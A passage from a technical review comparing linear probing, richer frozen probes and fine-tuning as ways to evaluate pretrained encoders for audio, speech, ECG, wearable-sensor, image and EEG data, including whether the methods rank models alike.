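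As in vision, the gains from these nonlinear probes could come from the readout or from the nonlinearity. Another readout in the study helps separate the two. It joins the tokens from different frequency bands at each moment and then pools over time, so the whole probe is still linear if the pooling is a plain average. On AudioSet, this readout raised EAT's score from 17.3 to 26.5 and Audio-MAE's from 8.4 to 16.5, more than half of what prototypes gained for these encoders. But it lowered the score for BEATs from 24.7 to 18.6, so no single readout suits every encoder.

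The choice of probe also changed how the models ranked. Averaged over five datasets of overlapping sounds, ASiT came second of the six encoders with the linear probe and last with prototypes.

### Speech

Speech researchers usually let the probe choose its own layers. A speech encoder outputs a vector *h*_{*l,t*} from each layer *l* every 20 milliseconds, and the evaluator trains a weighted sum of the layers together with the classifier:

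*z*ₜ = Σ_l *a*_l *h*_{*l,t*}, with *a*_l = exp(*p*_l) / Σ_k exp(*p*_k)

The encoder stays frozen, and the layer weights *p*_l add at most 25 parameters for common models. For some tasks, SUPERB, the field's best-known benchmark, then averages the weighted features over time and applies a linear classifier. For transcription, however, it uses a recurrent network with about 40 million parameters. A "probe" in speech research is therefore often nonlinear and can be large.

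In *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023) tested how much these choices matter by running nine frozen encoders on seven tasks, with two heads per task. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if both heads rank the encoders in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Task and measure | First head → second head | Average score | Rank correlation |
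|---|---|---|---|
| English audiobooks, % word errors | Recurrent → Conformer | 5.8 → 6.5 | 0.97 |
| English conversation, % word errors | Recurrent → convolutional | 34.2 → 32.4 | 0.56 |
| Welsh, % word errors | Recurrent → small dense network | 50.6 → 74.5 | 0.62 |
| Basque, % word errors | Recurrent → small dense network | 44.7 → 69.5 | 0.15 |
| Same speaker or not, % equal error rate | X-vector → ECAPA-TDNN | 5.2 → 2.8 | 0.75 |
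| Emotion, % accuracy | Average and linear → ECAPA-TDNN | 67.7 → 73.0 | 0.34 |
| Intent of a command, % accuracy | Average and linear → recurrent | 62.1 → 79.0 | 0.66 |

(The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Conformer and ECAPA-TDNN are networks that other researchers designed for transcription and speaker recognition.)

The encoders kept the same ranking across heads only on the audiobook task. On emotion recognition, WavLM Large scored highest with the linear head, at 75.3%, but HuBERT Base scored highest with the larger head, at 78.2%. All four large encoders beat their smaller versions with the linear head, but three of them scored below their smaller versions with the larger head. Zaiem and colleagues conclude that simple heads favour large encoders and may have encouraged researchers to build models bigger than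 necessary.

The larger heads also learned more of the task themselves. For emotion and intent, the head grew from fewer than 20,000 parameters to at least 7 million. As a control, the researchers fed the same heads a plain spectrogram instead of the encoder's output. On emotion, the larger head raised the spectrogram's accuracy from 48.5% to 65.7%. That 17.2-point gain was more than three times the encoders' average gain, so their average lead over the spectrogram fell from 19 points to 7. The larger head still makes the better emotion detector, but much less of its accuracy comes from pretraining.

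One experiment on emotion recognition separates the effect of the head from that of the layers. Averaged over four encoders, the linear head scored 67.5%, and its score didn't change when it was given the larger head's layer weights. The larger head scored 68.6% with the linear head's layer weights and 73.4% with its own. Most of the gain therefore required both the larger head and different layers, often earlier ones. In the EEG results, by contrast, moving to an earlier layer was usually enough to help a linear probe. The emotion experiment is good evidence that some layers of speech encoders hold information about emotion that averaging and a linear classifier can't use. However, the larger head can also use the order of the sounds, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of nonlinearity.

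Zaiem and colleagues kept every encoder frozen, so their results don't measure the gap between linear probing and fine-tuning. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* reports both for general audio encoders on Speech Commands. Linear probes recognise between 12% and 87% of the words, the best frozen probes between 85% and 97%, and fine-tuned models about 98%. For each encoder, a richer frozen probe closes at least about three quarters of the gap. Zaiem and colleagues left this dataset out because dedicated speech encoders already make extremely few errors on it under the usual protocol. Pretraining on speech may have made the words easy to separate, but those encoders also had the benefit of learned layer weights.

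### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) calls linear probing the leading way to compare ECG models, partly because good fine-tuning settings differ between models and take a lot of computation to find. Other papers report results for both linear probing and fine-tuning. *BenchECG and xECG* (2025), for example, repeats each with five random seeds.

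*Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) has the most detailed comparison, covering eight pretrained models on 26 tasks. The table gives AUROC in per cent for six of the models on four tasks, with a linear probe, an attentive probe and full fine-tuning, in that order.

| Encoder and its pretraining | ECG findings (PTB-XL) | Heart structure | Non-cardiac diagnoses | Patient's sex |
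|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder: diagnostic labels | 93.1 / 92.7 / 93.4 | 79.5 / 80.3 / 81.7 | 67.1 / 67.1 / 70.1 | 87.2 / 87.2 / 91.3 |
| ECG-JEPA: predicting features of hidden signal | 92.8 / 93.4 / 94.0 | 80.6 / 81.1 / 81.7 | 67.5 / 68.8 / 71.1 | 88.3 / 89.4 / 90.4 |
| ECG-CPC: predicting features of later signal | 90.4 / 93.1 / 94.9 | 80.0 / 82.2 / 83.1 | 68.0 / 70.3 / 71.9 | 87.3 / 91.8 / 93.3 |
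| MERL: matching ECGs to reports | 88.3 / 90.9 / 92.5 | 79.4 / 80.1 / 82.2 | 67.2 / 68.1 / 71.2 | 85.3 / 87.9 / 91.6 |
| ECG-FM: masking and matching | 84.1 / 88.4 / 92.7 | 76.7 / 77.2 / 77.2 | 59.9 / 61.6 / 71.9 | 85.3 / 82.6 / 91.9 |
| ECGFM-KED: matching ECGs to reports | 70.6 / 81.0 / 88.9 | 77.0 / 79.1 / 80.6 | 61.7 / 63.0 / 70.2 | 80.1 / 83.9 / 90.3 |

For ECGFounder, linear probing identifies ECG findings about as well as fine-tuning does. It trails fine-tuning by 0.3 points on PTB-XL and equals or beats it on four other datasets. This is unsurprising, since ECGFounder was pretrained on labels of the same kind. The gap grows to 3.0 points for non-cardiac diagnoses and 4.1 for sex. ECG-JEPA was pretrained without labels, yet its gap is also small, at 1.1 to 3.6 points on these tasks.

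ECG-CPC is more like the audio models. An attentive probe recovers 59% to 75% of its gap. On PTB-XL, ECG-CPC scores 3.7 points below S4, a smaller network trained from scratch, with a linear probe, but beats it by 0.8 points after fine-tuning. The linear probe therefore understates both ECG-CPC's absolute performance and its performance relative to the baseline.

The gaps for ECGFM-KED may instead come from a poorly suited learning rate, since Al-Masud and colleagues used the same one for all the linear probes. On CPSC-Extra, another dataset of ECG findings, its linear probe scored 55.3, close to guessing, while fine-tuning reached 82.4. The table leaves out ST-MEM and HuBERT-ECG because their published linear and fine-tuned scores are identical or nearly identical on many tasks, which suggests a mistake or fine-tuning that hardly changed the encoder. Unfortunately, ST-MEM is the only pure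 masked autoencoder in the benchmark.

The gap was larger for rare inherited diseases. *Towards Automated Diagnosis of Inherited Arrhythmias* (2026) used four ECG models to distinguish two inherited heart conditions from each other and from healthy controls. The average AUROC was 82.5 with linear probes and 90.4 after fine-tuning. ECGFounder gained 5.8 points from fine-tuning on this task, compared with 0.3 on PTB-XL.

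Al-Masud and colleagues also varied the number of labels on the heart-structure task. To match S4 trained on 250 to 1,000 recordings, a fine-tuned ECG-JEPA needed only 11% to 42% as many, ECG-CPC 21% to 40%, and ECGFounder 30% to 62%. So pretraining reduced the number of labels needed even when there were few, whereas in EEG-Arena it added almost nothing at the smallest label budget. The test included no frozen probes, so it doesn't show how the probing gap changes with the number of labels.

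### Pulse and motion sensors

Smartwatches measure the pulse with light, which is called photoplethysmography (PPG). In *Pulse-PPG* (2025), a linear probe on such data detected stress in daily life with an F1 score of 54.0%, against 38.6% for a naive baseline. *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (2025) compares models pretrained on PPG with models pretrained on general time series. The PPG models had their clearest advantage with frozen encoders, on targets visible in the waveform such as an irregular heartbeat. Full fine-tuning raised scores overall and narrowed that advantage.

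Frozen features from the general models were sometimes no better than those of a network with random weights. The models still had an early advantage when the researchers continued pretraining them on PPG, but it largely faded after about 3 million segments for one model and 12 million for another. Linear probe results on the original model predicted which tasks would benefit most.

Accelerometers, which record movement, provide the clearest cases where a linear probe is enough. Bräuer, Cauchi and Strodthoff (2026), in *Foundation models for movement data*, tested four pretrained models. The table omits one, NormWear, because its linear and fine-tuned scores are nearly the same throughout, which again suggests that fine-tuning had little effect. Each cell gives the linear, attentive and fine-tuned results. The activity scores are averages over six datasets.

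| Model | Recognising activities (AUROC, %) | Estimating height (average error, cm) |
|---|---|---|
| UniMTS | 92.7 / 94.3 / 92.5 | 12.9 / 12.6 / 12.3 |
| Oxford SSL | 92.6 / 93.2 / 92.7 | 97.2 / 9.8 / 14.3 |
| ElderNet | 92.9 / 93.2 / 93.7 | 98.6 / 11.5 / 11.1 |

For activities such as walking and sitting, the linear probe scores within a point of fine-tuning. For UniMTS, the attentive probe beats fine-tuning by almost two points, perhaps because fine-tuning all the weights at one learning rate damaged good features.

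The errors of nearly a metre in height must come from the training rather than the representation. A linear regression that ignored its input and always predicted the average height would be wrong by a few centimetres, so training must have failed to find even that solution. The optimiser, AdamW, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so at a rate of 0.0003, an offset that starts near zero would need more than half a million steps to reach 170. TinyHAR, a small network trained from scratch, had an error of 119 cm, which also points to the training rather than the frozen features. Bräuer and colleagues recommend pairing these models with a nonlinear head, but rescaling the heights before fitting the linear probe might have solved the problem.

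*IMU-Bench* (2026) includes two controls that most of these studies lack, training from scratch and a frozen random encoder. Its own wrist-sensor encoder, InrtlWrist, averaged a macro-F1 of 57.8% on four activity datasets when frozen and 63.9% after fine-tuning. Training from scratch gave 53.3%, and the frozen random encoder gave 26.2%. Fine-tuning therefore beat the frozen probe by 6.1 points and training from scratch by 10.6, so the frozen probe already captures part of what pretraining added.

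More than half of that gap comes from one dataset, Transf HAR, where fine-tuning raised the score from 72.7% to 86.1%. Its test data are later parts of the training recordings, so fine-tuning could also have adapted the model to the people in them. On the three datasets that test on new people, the average gain is about 3.7 points, and on one of them fine-tuning lowered the score. Fine-tuning also lowered the score for gestures, where the frozen InrtlWrist beat every fine-tuned competitor. On PADS, a clinical dataset, it lowered the score from 55.2% to 51.9%, but the frozen encoder was only 3.5 points better than a random one.

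Another wrist-sensor paper, *Bio-Inspired Self-Supervised Learning for Wrist-worn Accelerometer Data* (2026), uses linear probing as its main test so that fine-tuning can't compensate for weak features. On activity datasets like these, linear probing is usually only slightly less accurate than fine-tuning.

### What goes with a large gap

The evidence is strongest for the readout, which is how the probe combines the encoder's tokens. In the audio experiments, researchers changed only the readout and kept the encoder frozen, so the gains must come from the probe. Some of the gains may come from using a nonlinear readout, but the frequency-band readout shows that keeping the tokens' layout can account for a large part.

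Short and overlapping events probably make the problem worse. If a single summary vector has trouble representing several sounds, prototypes should help most on clips with several sounds, because they can match each one separately. The results are consistent with this explanation. Prototypes beat the attentive probe for all five encoders on AudioSet, but for only two of the five on ESC-50 and on Speech Commands. Large gaps can also occur without overlapping sounds, since Audio-MAE's linear probe scores 72 points below fine-tuning on ESC-50, where every clip has one label. No experiment here varied the length or number of events while holding the rest of the task constant.

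The link with reconstruction is weaker. Over the eight bird datasets, Bird-MAE ViT-B has an average gap of 26 points. SimCLR, an encoder pretrained on bird sounds by matching views, has a gap of 17, and prototypes lower its average score by a point. This fits the idea that reconstruction leaves more information in separate tokens, but the two encoders also differ in architecture and training data. Among the ECG models, ECGFM-KED has the largest gap on PTB-XL, although its training involved no reconstruction.

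A linear probe can hide the benefit of pretraining on data close to the task. Averaged over the bird datasets, the gap between linear probing and fine-tuning is about 26 points for both Audio-MAE, pretrained on general sounds, and Bird-MAE of the same size. Using prototypes instead of a linear probe reduces the gap to 18 points for Audio-MAE and 6 for Bird-MAE. Averaging each recording's features apparently obscures the calls in both encoders, and only the prototypes reveal that Bird-MAE represents birds much better. Bird-MAE was also trained for longer and with other changes to the method, so the pretraining data may not explain the whole difference. ECGFounder's larger gaps on tasks unlike its pretraining labels also suggest that closeness to the pretraining data matters, but those tasks differ in difficulty too.

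## Whether probing and fine-tuning rank models alike

Someone choosing between pretrained models needs the right order more than the right scores. A probe that takes forty points off masked autoencoders and fifteen off everything else may pick the wrong model. Suppose models A and B have probe scores *P*_A and *P*_B and probing gaps *G*_A and *G*_B, so that their fine-tuned scores are *P*_A + *G*_A and *P*_B + *G*_B. If A leads under the probe, it keeps its lead after fine-tuning only when

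*P*_A − *P*_B > *G*_B − *G*_A

Large gaps are therefore harmless if they are similar. The order changes when the gaps differ by more than the probe scores do.

### A high correlation with the wrong winner

Studies of ranking usually report Spearman's rank correlation,

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. The four models below are invented, and their probe scores are the same on both tasks.

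| Invented model | Linear probe | Fine-tuned, task 1 | Fine-tuned, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | 88 |
| B | 68 | 88 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 75 | 70 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 75 |

The correlation between probing and fine-tuning is 0.8 on both tasks, but the ranking errors affect the choice of model only on task 1. Probing reverses the order of the two best models there, so a user who picks the model that probes best loses eight points after fine-tuning. The same approach loses nothing on task 2, because probing reverses only the two worst models.

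This also happens with real models. In *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 23 models on 14 tasks with three-dimensional medical scans and tried to predict the results from statistics of the frozen features. On four tasks that involved outlining organs or lesions, one prediction rule had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the fine-tuned results and another had 0.56. Yet the best model on the first rule's shortlist of three fell an average of 1.23 points short of the overall winner, compared with only 0.16 points for the second rule.

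### Thirteen models from one family

*Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence of agreement. They pretrained 13 convolutional networks of different depths and widths on ImageNet, all with SimCLRv2, which learns by matching views of the same photograph. Fine-tuned accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with linear probe accuracy, and the line was flatter when more labels were available. The correlations and slopes in the table are calculated from their published scores.

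| | Linear probe | Fine-tuned, 1% of labels | Fine-tuned, 10% | Fine-tuned, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model, % accuracy | 71.7 | 57.9 | 68.4 | 76.3 |
| Largest model, % accuracy | 79.8 | 74.9 | 80.1 | 83.1 |
| Gain per point of probe accuracy | – | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Rank correlation with the probe | – | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With 1% of the labels, fine-tuning puts all 13 models in exactly the same order as the probe. With all the labels there are a few swaps between neighbours. The probing gaps then range only from 3.3 to 4.8 points, while the probe scores span 8.1, so the condition for keeping the order holds for most pairs. (The number of labels is not the only difference between the columns. With 1% or 10%, the fine-tuned networks also kept a layer that the probes and the 100% runs left out.)

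The agreement is weaker evidence about pretraining than it seems, because the models differ mainly in size and design. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues also trained each architecture from scratch on all the labels. Those scores, which involve no pretraining, have a rank correlation of 0.94 with the fine-tuned ones. Any reasonable test would rank a ResNet-152 above a ResNet-50. A harder test for a probe would be to rank models of the same size that learned in different ways.

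### Twenty-six models and eleven new datasets

In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) compared 26 encoders pretrained on ImageNet with many different methods. Each encoder was either a ResNet-50, which is convolutional, or a ViT-B, which is a transformer. They ranked the encoders on ImageNet using a linear probe, a nearest-neighbour classifier, and fine-tuning on 100%, 10% or 1% of the labels, then checked how well each ranking predicted the encoders' order on eleven other datasets.

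The linear probe was the best predictor on average, with a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.84 for nearest neighbours. Both predicted better when the new dataset had new categories, such as bird species, than when it had familiar categories in a new style of picture. In predicting nearest-neighbour rankings on new categories, the two probes reached correlations of 0.95 and 0.96, compared with 0.62 for full fine-tuning on ImageNet.

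These averages favour probes, because two of the three target rankings came from probes. More surprisingly, both probes also predicted the fine-tuned order on other datasets better than full fine-tuning on ImageNet, whose correlation with that order was 0.73 for new categories and 0.61 for new styles. Fine-tuning on 10% of the ImageNet labels predicted it best. Marks and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most of the new datasets are much smaller than ImageNet, so the number of training steps was similar.

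Feature scaling may also have affected the fine-tuned rankings. The probes normalised the features before classifying them, while the fine-tuning runs did not. Adding normalisation greatly improved fine-tuning on small datasets for MaskFeat, a masked model whose features are badly scaled, but made little difference for DINO. The fine-tuning recipe may therefore explain part of the ranking that the probes were predicting.

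### Small vision transformers

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) report the clearest disagreement between linear probing and fine-tuning in *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers*. They pretrained ViT-Tiny, which has 5.7 million weights, on ImageNet with MoCo v3, MAE, and their own variant, D-MAE, in which the small encoder also learns to imitate the attention patterns of a larger MAE. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, first with a linear probe and then after full fine-tuning.

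| Dataset | Training images | MoCo v3 | MAE | D-MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 2,000 | 93.2 → 94.8 | 48.9 → 85.8 | 77.1 → 95.2 |
| Pets | 4,000 | 83.5 → 87.8 | 25.0 → 76.5 | 55.5 → 89.1 |
| Aircraft | 7,000 | 44.8 → 73.7 | 12.8 → 64.6 | 20.1 → 79.2 |
| Cars | 8,000 | 44.5 → 83.9 | 8.8 → 78.8 | 16.4 → 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 73.4 → 83.9 | 31.0 → 78.9 | 58.4 → 85.0 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 438,000 | 36.2 → 54.5 | 1.4 → 60.6 | 10.7 → 63.6 |
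| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 62.1 → 76.8 | 23.3 → 78.0 | 42.0 → 78.4 |

MoCo v3 beats MAE under the probe on all seven datasets. After fine-tuning, it wins on the five smaller datasets but loses on the two largest. It also lost to MAE after fine-tuning in the original experiment, which used a larger encoder. On ImageNet, MoCo v3 leads by 38.8 points under the probe, but MAE gains 40.0 points more from fine-tuning and finishes 1.2 points ahead.

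Despite these results, probes can misrank models even when labels are scarce. D-MAE trails MoCo v3 by 15 to 28 points under the probe on every dataset, but beats it on every dataset after fine-tuning, even with 2,000 training images. On iNaturalist, the fine-tuned MoCo v3 scored four points below the same network trained from random weights, which reached 58.7%.

Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the reversals to the lower layers. In one experiment they kept only the first few pretrained blocks and gave the rest random weights before fine-tuning on ImageNet. This preserved most of the benefit of pretraining, though the higher blocks mattered more on small datasets. A probe on the final layer doesn't directly measure how good a starting point the lower layers are.

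Fine-tuned scores also depend on the readout. MoCo v3 scored 76.8% on ImageNet when its tokens were averaged and 73.7% with its usual summary token. This 3.1-point difference is larger than the 1.2-point gap between MoCo v3 and MAE.

### Recent results from images, scans and EEG

Rankings can change even when the encoder stays frozen. *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026) compared encoders on a fine-grained image task with very few labels. MAE did poorly with linear probes. With a random forest, a nonlinear classifier built from decision trees, it reached an AUROC of 60.3, compared with 59.6 for SigLIP2, a model trained on images and text. Those two are nearly tied, but MAE's lead over DINOv3, which scored 49.7, is more convincing.

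For medical scans, Tang and colleagues tested several standard formulas meant to predict fine-tuned performance from frozen features. One of these, LogME, estimates how well a linear model could explain the labels. They compared the predicted and actual rankings using Kendall's correlation, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, adjusted for ties. LogME scored −0.11 on the four outlining tasks and 0.05 on five tasks that predict a diagnosis or a number, so it was close to useless for ranking the models. LogME is a substitute for a trained probe and may do worse than one. The 23 models also include convolutional networks and transformers, pretrained in several ways, so the gap between frozen and fine-tuned performance probably varies among them.

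InsightRank, the paper's own method, raised the correlation on the five prediction tasks to 0.35, although it was developed on those tasks. Its shortlist of three still missed the winner on all five. Another formula, H-score, had a slightly negative correlation and found the winner on one task.

*OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of ten EEG models changed substantially between linear probing and fine-tuning. BrainOmni ranked first under linear probing but outside the top three after fine-tuning. By contrast, *Brain4FMs* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.82 between frozen and fine-tuned scores and concludes that frozen tests largely preserve the order of the models.

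That correlation does not support the conclusion, because it pools 414 pairs of model and dataset. Some datasets are easy for every model and others are hard for every model, and this alone produces a high correlation. Suppose two models are tested on five datasets of very different difficulty, and fine-tuning reverses their order on every one. Pooling the ten results gives sums of *d*² = 10 and a correlation of

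1 − 60/990 = 0.94

although the probe picked the wrong model all five times. The correlation has to be computed separately within each dataset to show whether a probe can choose between models. Shen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning added 3.3 AUROC points on average but 47.2 for one model on one dataset, and gains that uneven can easily change the order.

Fine-tuned rankings also have problems. Shahi, Aristimunha and Delorme (2026), in *EEGDash Corpus*, pretrained the EEG model REVE-Base twice on public recordings, with different random seeds, and compared the results with the released weights. The scores are averages over seven tasks, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

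| Version of REVE-Base | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights | 0.333 | 0.325 published, 0.301 rerun |
| Retrained, first seed | 0.324 | 0.287 |
| Retrained, second seed | 0.337 | 0.260 |
| Untrained | 0.200 | 0.205 |

Under the probe, the released and retrained models tie. After fine-tuning, the retrained models average 0.273, while the released weights scored 0.301 when Shahi and colleagues fine-tuned them. The published score of 0.325 makes the retrained models look worse because it came from a different training schedule from the one in the public benchmark software. The 0.028 difference between the released and retrained models is about the same as the difference between the two seeds. The seeds also ranked in opposite order under the two protocols, so a ranking means little when models are this close.

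Researchers also use rankings to decide what to build next. Lu and colleagues found that larger EEG models ranked higher under linear probing, and concluded that scaling up helps. Probing itself may have favoured the larger models, as simple heads favoured large encoders in Zaiem and colleagues' speech results. However, Chen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size in EEG-Arena under either probing or fine-tuning, so the choice of protocol cannot fully explain why the two EEG studies disagree.

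### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which models the researchers compared. The SimCLRv2 models share a pretraining objective and have similar gaps between probing and fine-tuning accuracy, so both methods rank them alike. MAE and MoCo v3 have different objectives and very different gaps, so their order can reverse. Gaps can also differ under a single objective, as they did when He and colleagues shortened MAE's decoder.

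Marks and colleagues dispute the role of the objective, concluding that masked models have large gaps mainly because they tend to be transformers. In their data, transformers gained more from fine-tuning than convolutional networks with similar probe scores. DINO and MoCo v3, which they tested on both architectures, showed the same pattern. Architecture evidently affects the gap, but it can't explain the reversals between MAE and MoCo v3, because the original experiment and Wang, Gao and colleagues each used the same transformer for both methods.

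The studies also define the correct ranking of models differently. Marks and colleagues average over targets that are mostly probes, and probe results predict other probe results well. Wang, Gao and colleagues treat fine-tuned accuracy as the measure of usefulness, so every disagreement counts against the probe. A test on frozen features suits a user who will search a photo collection by nearest neighbours. If the user will fine-tune the model, a short fine-tuning run on a fraction of the labels resembles the final use more closely, and it was also the better predictor in the 26-model comparison.
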